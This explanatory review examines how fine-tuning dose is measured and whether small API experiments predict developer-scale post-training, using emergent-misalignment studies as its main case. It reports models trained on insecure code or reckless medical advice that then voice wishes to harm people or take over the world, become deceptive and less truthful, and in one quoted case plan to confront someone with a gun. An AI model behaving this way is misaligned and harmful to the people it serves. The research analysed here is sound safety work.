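# Dose mismatch between small API fine-tuning runs and developer-scale post-training

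## How outside researchers and developers fine-tune models

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. The companies that build large language models fine-tune them on up to several million examples as part of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Outside researchers also fine-tune models to test how training data shapes behaviour. They usually use a few hundred to a few thousand examples, often through a paid online service run by the model's developer.

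The difference in size matters because researchers want to use small experiments to learn about large training runs. Whether they can depends partly on what "scaling up" means. A developer might train on more examples of the same behaviour, mix the same examples into far more unrelated data, or train on the same examples and then do much more training on other data. An effect could persist under one of these changes and disappear under another. *Target examples* are the training examples that show the behaviour under study, the *dose* is how much training on them a model receives, and the *share* is their fraction of all the examples in the same run.

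### Training stages and terms

A large language model is first pretrained on enormous amounts of text. At each point in the text, a training program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data and code along with the models. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then ran a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

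After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, usually comes first. The data are prompts with example responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the program computes a loss,

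L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives the response a low probability, and changes the weights so as to shrink it. This is the same arithmetic as in pretraining. Only the text differs, and the program normally counts the tokens of the response and ignores those of the prompt.

Many recipes then use preference tuning, where each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its SFT version. The results depend on the settings as well as the data. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tried a grid of settings on a 4-billion-weight model, and the worst of them left the model performing below the SFT version it started from.

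In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. These are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the older arrangement, in which developers train a separate reward model to do the scoring. Newer recipes rely more on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, so that the model moves towards answers that scored above the average. Because the model writes the answers, an RL dataset consists of prompts, and its size is not directly comparable with that of an SFT dataset.

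The program works through a dataset in batches. Each batch produces one update of the weights, called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets the size of that update. An epoch is one complete pass through the data. For example, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which took 43 steps.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train an adapter instead. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind, each original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training produces a correction, (α/r)BA, that is added to W. B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction. A rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 with α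 at 64.

### What a fine-tuning API lets a customer set and see

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software use a company's service over the internet. With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads a file of examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The customer can then send prompts to the fine-tuned model, but the developer keeps the weights.

According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer must specify the starting model, the training file and the training method. The starting model can be one the customer has already fine-tuned, so customers can chain runs. The customer can follow the job's status while it runs. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three.

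Saving a copy of the model only at the end of each epoch limits how finely researchers can study dose. In a one-epoch run, the customer can examine the model only before and after training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy about every five steps when they trained open models, whose weights anyone can download. They had no such access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they varied the learning rate instead, down to 0.03 times the original setting. Outsiders also cannot inspect how OpenAI updates the weights, so they rely partly on reports to know what kind of training it uses. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the service as updating the full weights, whereas OpenAI's guide mentions only that the company uses the customer's file "to update the model's weights".

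In its guide, OpenAI requires at least 10 examples in a training file and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It recommends starting with 50 good examples and advises customers who see no effect at that size to rethink the task before adding data. These figures are for customers who want one narrow thing, such as a consistent output format or a better classifier, and whose examples directly demonstrate the behaviour they want. Most safety researchers want to change behaviour that their examples never touch, and we can't infer from these figures how much data that takes.

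OpenAI also tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many test outputs in a category fail. Researchers who study harmful behaviour through this service can therefore experiment only on models that passed. If a larger dose produces an openly dangerous model, they may receive a notice of failed checks instead of a model they can study.

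### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known result from a small API run, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm or kill people, or a desire to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples "emergent misalignment". Models they fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, so the effect came from the flaws in the code rather than from fine-tuning itself.

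The rate of bad answers was about 20% on eight questions and about 6% on a separate set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after the fact, for "showcasing interesting behavior", but fixed the 48 in advance. That makes 6% the fairer estimate of how far the misbehaviour spread. The eight questions have nonetheless become a standard test, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses them, with 30 answers to each.

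Other groups have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Researchers at OpenAI did so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), then generated sets of 6,000 requests in other domains, with incorrect advice as the answers. Training on each of these sets made the model more misaligned than training on insecure code did, which the researchers attributed to how they had generated the data. Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code with GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code. The rate of misaligned behaviour was higher after insecure code, by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 on a broader test of their own.

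The result is less consistent in models other than GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on the same kind of data, and only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two repeated runs. The effect can be stark when it appears. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the twelve, the opening of a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code finished with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code finished with a plan to "track them down and confront them with a gun". Later studies have also tracked how the effect builds up during a run, which the original design could not show for GPT-4o.

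### OpenAI closes its platform

OpenAI began shutting down the fine-tuning service behind these experiments on 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, when it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

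Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. The web-technology site Digital Matters reported in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions leave the API on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. Its checklist of 4 December, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as closing in January. If OpenAI keeps to its rule, the models fine-tuned from them will become unavailable at the same time. Nobody outside the company will then be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment at a different dose or put new questions to the models it produced.

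Open models are the obvious substitute, and researchers had begun using them alongside OpenAI's. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained the Qwen models with rank-32 adapters through Tinker, a hosted training service. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. Open models make dose easier to study because researchers can choose the number of steps and save the model at any point. However, using them instead of OpenAI's models leaves OpenAI's untested, and adapter training differs from full-weight training in ways that could change the size of an effect.

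### How much data developers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full counts of the examples used in their leading models' post-training, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how large 6,000 examples would be relative to GPT-4o's own post-training. The available figures come from developers who release their models openly, and even they report them unevenly. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain that in most reports "the details a team would actually need are the least disclosed".

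Olmo 3 is the most thoroughly documented case. Its Instruct version, which answers directly without writing out a long chain of reasoning, went through SFT on Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a dataset of 2,152,112 examples. Ettinger and colleagues then trained it on 259,922 preference pairs, followed by RL on 171,950 prompts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 SFT prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models of the institute's previous generation, so the SFT dataset more than doubled in about a year.

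Chang and colleagues, at Amazon, ran SFT on an openly released base model, using 9,014,929 examples from 17 public datasets, with 27 billion tokens counting towards the loss. The run lasted three epochs on 512 processors, though scores on held-out tests flattened within the first epoch. They took a checkpoint from a little over halfway through the run and trained it further in seven stages of RL: reasoning, coding, instruction-following, three kinds of work with software tools, and finally human preferences. The reasoning stage used 121,161 prompts and the coding stage used 29,405 problems.

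In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA reports 204,800 samples for the first SFT stage and 19,200 for the second. Each first-stage sample is a packed sequence of 294,912 tokens containing many separate examples, so the count is not directly comparable to Amazon's nine million. NVIDIA's later report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), equates 100 packed samples with about 9,100 original records. At the same density, and allowing for the later report's longer sequences, Ultra's first stage would contain around ten million examples. That estimate is rough because the two data mixes differ, but it is a better guide than the raw 204,800.

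*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a smaller project in the same range, with about 2.94 million SFT examples and 195,000 preference pairs for an Arabic–English model.

| Run | SFT examples | Multiple of the insecure-code set | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code on GPT-4o (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 | 1 | None |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*) | 939,104 | 157 | Preference tuning, RL |
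| Olmo 3 Instruct (Ettinger and colleagues) | 2,152,112 | 359 | 259,922 preference pairs, RL |
| Arabic–English model (*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*) | about 2,940,000 | 490 | about 195,000 preference pairs |
| Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) | 9,014,929 | 1,502 | Seven RL stages |

The multiples exaggerate the gap in one respect, because all 6,000 insecure-code examples are target examples, whereas a developer's millions cover dozens of subjects. About 110,000 of the Olmo 3 examples, or 5% of the mix, concern safety. That is 18 times the size of the insecure-code set, while the full mix is 359 times its size. The same mix has a component labelled "hardcoded" with just 69 examples, roughly one in 31,000. A developer's run can therefore include doses as small as an outsider's, but they are mixed with many more examples on other subjects.

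Outside researchers sometimes do larger runs. Because the Allen Institute publishes its datasets, Mahadik and colleagues were able to run SFT and DPO on the Dolci data, using Qwen models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. The preference tuning and its evaluations alone took nearly 12,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips. A well-funded academic group could do that much computation, though the models were far smaller than GPT-4o is thought to be.

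### Where the examples fall in the sequence

API fine-tuning starts from a model that the developer has already post-trained, as with the GPT-4.1 models that OpenAI lists for SFT. The customer's file is then the last data the model learns from before anyone tests it. In the insecure-code experiment, every example in that file showed the assistant writing insecure code.

A developer's fine-tuning examples are part of a much larger body of training. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the safety examples were mixed with two million others, on subjects from algebra to tool use. The model had already been trained on some instruction data as early as midtraining, and had then been through SFT on reasoning data. Afterwards came preference tuning, in which about 10% of the pairs also concerned safety, and then RL on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. So some of the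 later training added to the earlier safety training, and the rest was unrelated to it.

NVIDIA's recent pipeline is even longer. After two stages of SFT on Nemotron 3.5 Super, its engineers ran 120 steps of RL and trained six specialist versions for skills such as reasoning, video and chat. They then trained a single model on its own answers, guided by the specialists' probabilities for each token. What the model learned from the SFT examples reached users only if it lasted through these later stages.

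Researchers can test a small set of examples by mixing it into ordinary post-training data, which is much closer to what a developer does with new data than fine-tuning a finished model through an API. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* did this with about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs, written to instil particular norms. The new SFT examples made up about one in a thousand of the SFT data. The team trained three models: one without the new data, one with only the new SFT examples, and one with the preference pairs as well. Measuring the effect of 2,800 examples this way means repeating an SFT run of nearly three million, which partly explains why most outside researchers upload a small file to a finished model instead.

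## What counts as dose

Researchers usually describe a training run by its number of examples. Two runs with the same number of examples can differ more than tenfold in how much text the model is trained to produce, and even more in the number of weight updates. Whether a small dose predicts the effect of a large one therefore depends partly on the unit used to measure dose.

### Examples and tokens

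The simplest measure counts how many times the model trains on a target example:

examples seen = N × E,

where N is the number of distinct target examples and E is the number of epochs. For the insecure-code run this is 6,000 × 1. Developers often make more than one pass. The Olmo 3 team ran SFT on more than two million examples for two epochs, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The model saw over four million examples in all, so the gap between the two runs is twice what the dataset sizes suggest.

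Counting examples ignores their length. One example might be a one-line refusal and another the transcript of a long piece of work. Counting tokens corrects for this:

loss-carrying tokens = E × (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N),

where nᵢ is the number of tokens in response i that enter the loss. When a paper gives only an average length L, the usual approximation is N × E × L. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call N × L the "dataset volume" and model accuracy as a power law in volume and model size. If L includes the prompt, the product overstates the dose.

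O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets, which differed 18- to 23-fold in loss-carrying tokens per example. Models trained on the datasets with more tokens improved less over their starting point. This shows that a token count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. It doesn't show that extra tokens do harm, because the datasets also differed in subject. A thousand near-copies of one response contain many tokens but little information, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that two datasets with equal token counts can differ in diversity, redundancy, quality and relevance to the task.

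### Gradient steps

A third measure counts updates of the weights:

gradient steps = N × E ÷ B,

rounded up, where B is the batch size. This is the measure on which apparently similar experiments differ most. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 examples, for one epoch, in batches of 4. That makes 1,500 steps. The 5,400 examples that Schreiber and Goldstein used, in batches of 128, made only 43. The datasets differ in size by 11%, and the number of steps differs 35-fold.

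The step count matters because each update moves the weights by roughly the same amount, whether the batch holds 4 examples or 128. The program averages the gradients (the directions of change that would reduce the loss) of all the examples in the batch. An optimiser from the Adam family, which the field almost always uses, then rescales the result so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. At the same learning rate, 1,500 steps could move the weights up to 35 times as far as 43 steps. The real ratio would be smaller, since updates from small batches are noisier and partly cancel out.

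How much batch size changes the outcome depends on what the researcher measures. O'Neill and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to 64 with 5,000 examples, so their runs ranged from 625 steps to 79. Smaller batches reached a lower loss, but batch size explained no more than 7% of the variation in final loss, while the choice of dataset explained 56–87%. This is reassuring for anyone who cares only about the trained task, but less so for anyone studying a side effect such as emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein saw appear mostly after the model had learned the task.

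When batches are huge, step counts err in the other direction and understate the dose. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a training stage in which each update uses more than a thousand sequences and over 100 million token positions. One step covers more text than many outside researchers use in a whole project. Batch size also tends to grow with the dataset. In *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), adapters trained on larger datasets, up to 200,000 samples, tolerated larger batches without losing accuracy. A developer with a thousand times the data may therefore take far fewer than a thousand times the steps.

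### Steps weighted by learning rate

Steps differ in size, so a fuller measure adds up the learning rates:

weighted steps = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_S,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and S is the number of steps. Researchers sometimes use this measure without naming it. In most of the runs in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), the learning rate started at 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell in a straight line to zero over one epoch. For longer runs the researchers held it constant at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, half the starting value. The sum over the first epoch is then about the same, which was their aim.

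Weighted steps also reflect changes that the other measures don't. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default, most of the misalignment disappeared. The examples, tokens and steps stayed the same, but the dose in weighted steps fell by 97%.

Comparing weighted steps between studies is harder. Ouyang and colleagues doubled a base learning rate that they give only as a symbol, so readers can't compute their total. Adapter runs also use much higher learning rates than full-weight runs, so equal totals aren't equivalent across the two methods. Based on its experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells adapter training, puts the best learning rate for adapters at about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues put it at about 33 times.

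Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring how well the model has fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) plots misalignment against training loss. In most of its runs, misalignment rose as the loss fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. Training loss is a convenient scale for comparing runs on one dataset, but O'Neill and colleagues found that absolute losses aren't comparable across datasets. Loss is also a result of training, so researchers can't set it in advance.

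### Share

All the measures so far can be applied to the target examples alone. Share compares them with the rest of the run:

share = target examples ÷ all examples in the run.

The percentage of target examples in a dataset doesn't show how many there are, since 60 in 6,000 and 20,000 in two million are both 1%. The percentage also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens, because a category of short examples can be a tenth of a dataset's examples but less than a hundredth of its tokens.

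Experiments that vary the share of target examples often vary their number too. Ouyang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 and reduced the proportion of incorrect answers from 90% to 10%, which also reduced their number from 5,400 to 600. If a model behaves better at 10%, the cause could be the additional correct answers or the smaller number of incorrect ones. Separating the two requires a run with only the 600 incorrect answers, or one that adds correct answers to all 5,400 incorrect ones.

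### How large is a developer's dose?

A developer's run can look small when measured in examples. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes how Agents-A1, a model with 35 billion weights, was trained to carry out long tasks with software tools. The SFT dataset has about 100,000 examples, compared with the nine million that Amazon used for Rufus-Air. But each example is a trajectory, a full record of the steps in one task, and the average length is 45,000 tokens, which brings the total to about 4.5 billion. The loss covers only the response tokens, so the dose in loss-carrying tokens is lower, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Amazon's run had 27 billion loss-carrying tokens, or about 3,000 per example.

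| Run | Examples seen | Batch size | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Ouyang and colleagues) | 6,000 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Open models (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 5,400 | 128 | 43 |
| Agents-A1, SFT (*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*) | about 100,000 | 16 | about 2,150 to 6,250 |

The step count for Agents-A1 is a range because the batch size is ambiguous. If the 16 items in a batch are single trajectories, the run takes 6,250 steps. The team packs short examples together into sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, and if the 16 items are these packed sequences, the run takes about 2,150 steps. Even the higher figure is only about four times the number of steps in the GPT-4o study, although the Agents-A1 dataset contains billions of tokens.

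These figures cover a whole training stage, and the part aimed at one behaviour can be much smaller, as with Olmo 3's safety examples. The Agents-A1 team trained a specialist search model with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 questions, a third of the number of examples in the insecure-code set. The team's instruction-following data consist of 13,000 items from an NVIDIA dataset and 10,000 items of its own. Comparing thousands of examples with millions can therefore overstate the gap for a single behaviour.

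Counting only the target examples can overcorrect, because it assumes that the rest of the data has no effect on the behaviour. The insecure-code experiment is a counterexample, since a developer sorting data by subject would have filed all its examples under programming. In a mix of two million examples, many not labelled as safety data may still teach the model how an assistant behaves. The labelled part is best treated as a lower bound on the developer's dose and the whole dataset as an upper bound, though for most behaviours the two are far apart.

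### Repeated and fresh examples

Ten passes over 500 examples count as the same dose as one pass over 5,000, whether dose is measured in examples seen, tokens or steps. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the two are equivalent.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested this on long reasoning data, in which each response works through a problem at length before answering. They used a batch size of one and fixed the number of updates at 51,200, so halving the dataset meant doubling the epochs. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model averaged 17% on three tests of mathematics and science after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. Scores stopped rising once the model could predict nearly every token of its training responses. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers, since unfinished ones got no credit. Models completed 24% of their answers after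 one epoch and about 89% after 32. But the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at eight epochs and scored well below that peak by 128.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. At a fixed 640 steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, in batches eight times as large, did better still. Additional examples therefore helped, as long as training repeated each one.

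O'Neill and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on their business tasks. When they trained on 10,000 fresh examples instead of repeating 5,000, with the total number of examples seen unchanged, held-out loss was lower in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. Held-out loss rose after about two epochs.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups used different measures. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw held-out loss rise with repetition while test scores improved, and in O'Neill and colleagues' main sweep, graded output quality held steady or rose through eight epochs. Held-out loss measures how closely a model matches the wording of new examples, and a model can get worse at that while getting better at the task. Test scores are more relevant to researchers who study what models do. Repetition can still have side effects. In one of O'Neill and colleagues'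 runs, a model's score for following general instructions dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

Extra passes over the same data seem to add little to emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 31.9%, 33.0% and 33.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after one, two and three epochs of SFT. The two extra passes raised the rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the effect was present after the first pass, so we can't tell from these figures whether fresh examples would have raised the rate further.

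Repetition also interferes with attempts to scale an experiment up at a constant share. The number of passes over the target set is

passes = share × examples seen in the whole run ÷ distinct target examples.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 target examples and wants them to make up 5% of the training data. Each one appears once in a run of 20,000 examples, but 100 times in a run of two million. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference as a reason why small tests of pretraining mixtures fail to predict large runs. It cites earlier work in which about four repetitions of a pretraining dataset were as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Repeating the examples 100 times would be far outside that range, even though their share is still 5%.

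### What an adapter can hold

Many outside runs train an adapter, while developers usually update all the weights in their main SFT runs. An adapter has fewer trainable parameters, so it can store less of what it learns. If it reaches its capacity, a dose-response curve will flatten for a reason unrelated to the behaviour.

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on two public datasets, one for instruction-following and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier they slowed. Adapters did best when they covered all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even with the same number of trainable weights.

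The company offers a rough test for whether an adapter is large enough. A network can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. An adapter should therefore have room to spare when

2 × trainable weights > loss-carrying tokens.

A rank-32 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Schreiber and Goldstein trained, has about 87 million weights and can store about 175 million bits. Their 5,400 examples would have to average more than 32,000 response tokens each to fill it. Amazon's 27 billion tokens would fill it about 150 times over. The test is conservative, since learning a general habit takes far less space than memorising every response that displays it.

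In a later study, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the storage directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memory. On a very small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-16 adapters stored the most, and rank-1 adapters stored 2.4 bits. On two Qwen models with up to 1.5 billion weights, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. These results support the 2-bit rule for adapters that cover all layers, but only after very long training. Storage on the small model was still rising slowly after 256,000 steps, so a 43-step run falls far short of the limit.

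At the size of a typical outside experiment, adapters nearly match full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 of their matched comparisons, but the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. Raising the rank beyond 64 improved results very little. The gap widens with much more data. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that adapters of the usual low ranks learned less than full fine-tuning on about 100,000 prompt-response pairs and on about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), which used adapters to store the contents of documents, the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled. That study used at most 99 documents and ran each setting once, so its exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

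If an effect levels off as researchers add examples to an adapter run, they can repeat the largest run at a higher rank. A stronger effect would suggest that the adapter's capacity had limited the earlier result. An unchanged effect would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because adapters don't always use all their capacity. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that the rank adapters actually used grew more slowly than their nominal rank. Batch size can also matter, since Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches sometimes hurt adapters more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank doesn't fix this.

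Capacity is much less of a concern in reinforcement learning, where the model learns only from the score each answer receives. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each score supplies about one bit of information. In its run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter with three million weights matched full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training data for a simple task. The model stored 92% of the secret information under SFT but none under reinforcement learning, because there it rarely produced the secrets by chance and so earned no reward for them.

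### Three ways to scale up

Suppose a small run on 6,000 target examples produces some effect. A developer's run could be larger in three ways, each changing a different part of the dose.

The developer trains on more target examples, such as 60,000 or 600,000 examples of the same behaviour. The share stays at 100%, while the number of examples seen, tokens and usually steps rises. Only this one of the three increases the dose of the behaviour itself.

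The developer may dilute the 6,000 examples by mixing them into a much larger dataset. They would make up 0.28% of Olmo 3's two million examples, and with batches of 128, a target example would appear about once every three steps. The model still sees all 6,000, but most of each update comes from other data.

*Later training.* The developer trains on the 6,000 examples first and on the two million afterwards. The target examples fill every batch in the first stage and have their whole effect before the other training begins. The result then depends on how much of that effect remains after the second stage.

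Dilution and later training can use exactly the same data, and so the same number of examples and tokens, yet produce different models. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, either mixed together or one after the other. Mixing did better for all six pairs, by an average of 4.8 percentage points across both skills. About three-quarters of the gap came from models forgetting the first skill when the two were trained in sequence. The study tested only competition mathematics, so the gap may be quite different in size for an assistant's values or manners.

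## How an effect grows within one small run

A researcher can plot the size of an effect against the dose (a dose-response curve) from a single run by saving the model every few steps and testing each copy. In most published runs, the model learns the trained task quickly, and side effects such as emergent misalignment appear at the same time or later. These side effects then level off, unless the model starts writing incoherent text first. A run that ends early can miss an effect that a somewhat longer run would have produced.

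### Following misalignment step by step

The most detailed curves come from Schreiber and Goldstein, who tested their 12 open models repeatedly during training on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Their test has 240 sentence openings, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power-seeking and violence. Each model completed every opening three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

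Any fine-tuning can erode a model's alignment a little. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference:

alignment gap = mean score after secure code − mean score after insecure code.

A run counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower (p < 0.05). Each model was trained twice with different random seeds, which control chance elements of a run such as the order of the examples.

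Two open models became misaligned with both seeds. The gap was 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three other models showed the effect with one seed, and six showed it with neither. The last model has results for only one seed, which showed no effect.

The count of two models out of 12 depends heavily on the cutoff. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 in its first run, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but its p-value was 0.051, so the run counted as unaffected. Its second run had a gap of 2.06 and counted as misaligned. A slightly larger sample might well have raised the count to three. Chance also matters a lot at this scale, since Llama's gap doubled between runs when only the seed changed.

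### When the misalignment appeared

To find out how much of the task a model had learned at each checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein scored the security of the code it wrote for new requests. This score falls as the model learns to write insecure code, so

task progress = (initial score − current score) ÷ (initial score − final score).

For each of the seven misaligned runs, they then worked backwards from the end to the last checkpoint without a significant alignment gap.

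| Model | Run | Last step without a significant gap | Insecure examples seen by then | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

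The example counts are the steps multiplied by the batch size of 128. The steps are approximate because the paper gives the checkpoint interval as five steps but lists checkpoints at multiples of four.

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the gap became significant. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 examples would probably have found no misalignment in these runs, and one that stopped at 3,000 would have found it in three. The number of examples needed varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after 1,000 examples, while its base version, which has had no post-training, took more than four times as many.

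The same training also made some models less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein measured this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores fell significantly in 13 runs, nearly twice as many as showed misalignment. In 11 of them the drop came late, after the model had learned 99% of the task on average. In the other two it came almost immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 5.9% of the task by its last unaffected checkpoint, and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it. Truthfulness and misalignment changed at different doses, so a run has no single dose at which side effects begin.

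### GPT-4o at a lower learning rate

Because Schreiber and Goldstein had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, they tried splitting the data and fine-tuning in instalments, for example 100 examples and then another 100. Small instalments produced no measurable change and large ones skipped past the onset of the effect, so they used a lower learning rate instead.

At the default learning rate, the alignment gap was 2.38 points. At 0.03 times that rate, which is 3% of the original dose in weighted steps, the gap was 0.56 points, or 76.5% smaller, and the model still learned 97.7% of the task.

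Neither curve is close to a straight line. If misalignment grew in proportion to weighted steps, 3% of the dose would have produced about 3% of the gap, or 0.07 points, but it produced about a quarter of the gap. The remaining 97% added very little to the task and three-quarters of the misalignment, which supports the idea that the model learns the task first. The result doesn't support a safe threshold, because GPT-4o was already measurably worse at the lowest dose anyone tried. With only two points on the curve, we can't tell what happens between them.

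### Why medical advice acts sooner

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned, and much earlier. In 11 of them, the last checkpoint without a significant gap fell between steps 1 and 4, compared with steps 8 to 36 for code. The twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had a significant gap at every checkpoint. If the batches were again 128 examples, most of these models needed about 500 examples or fewer.

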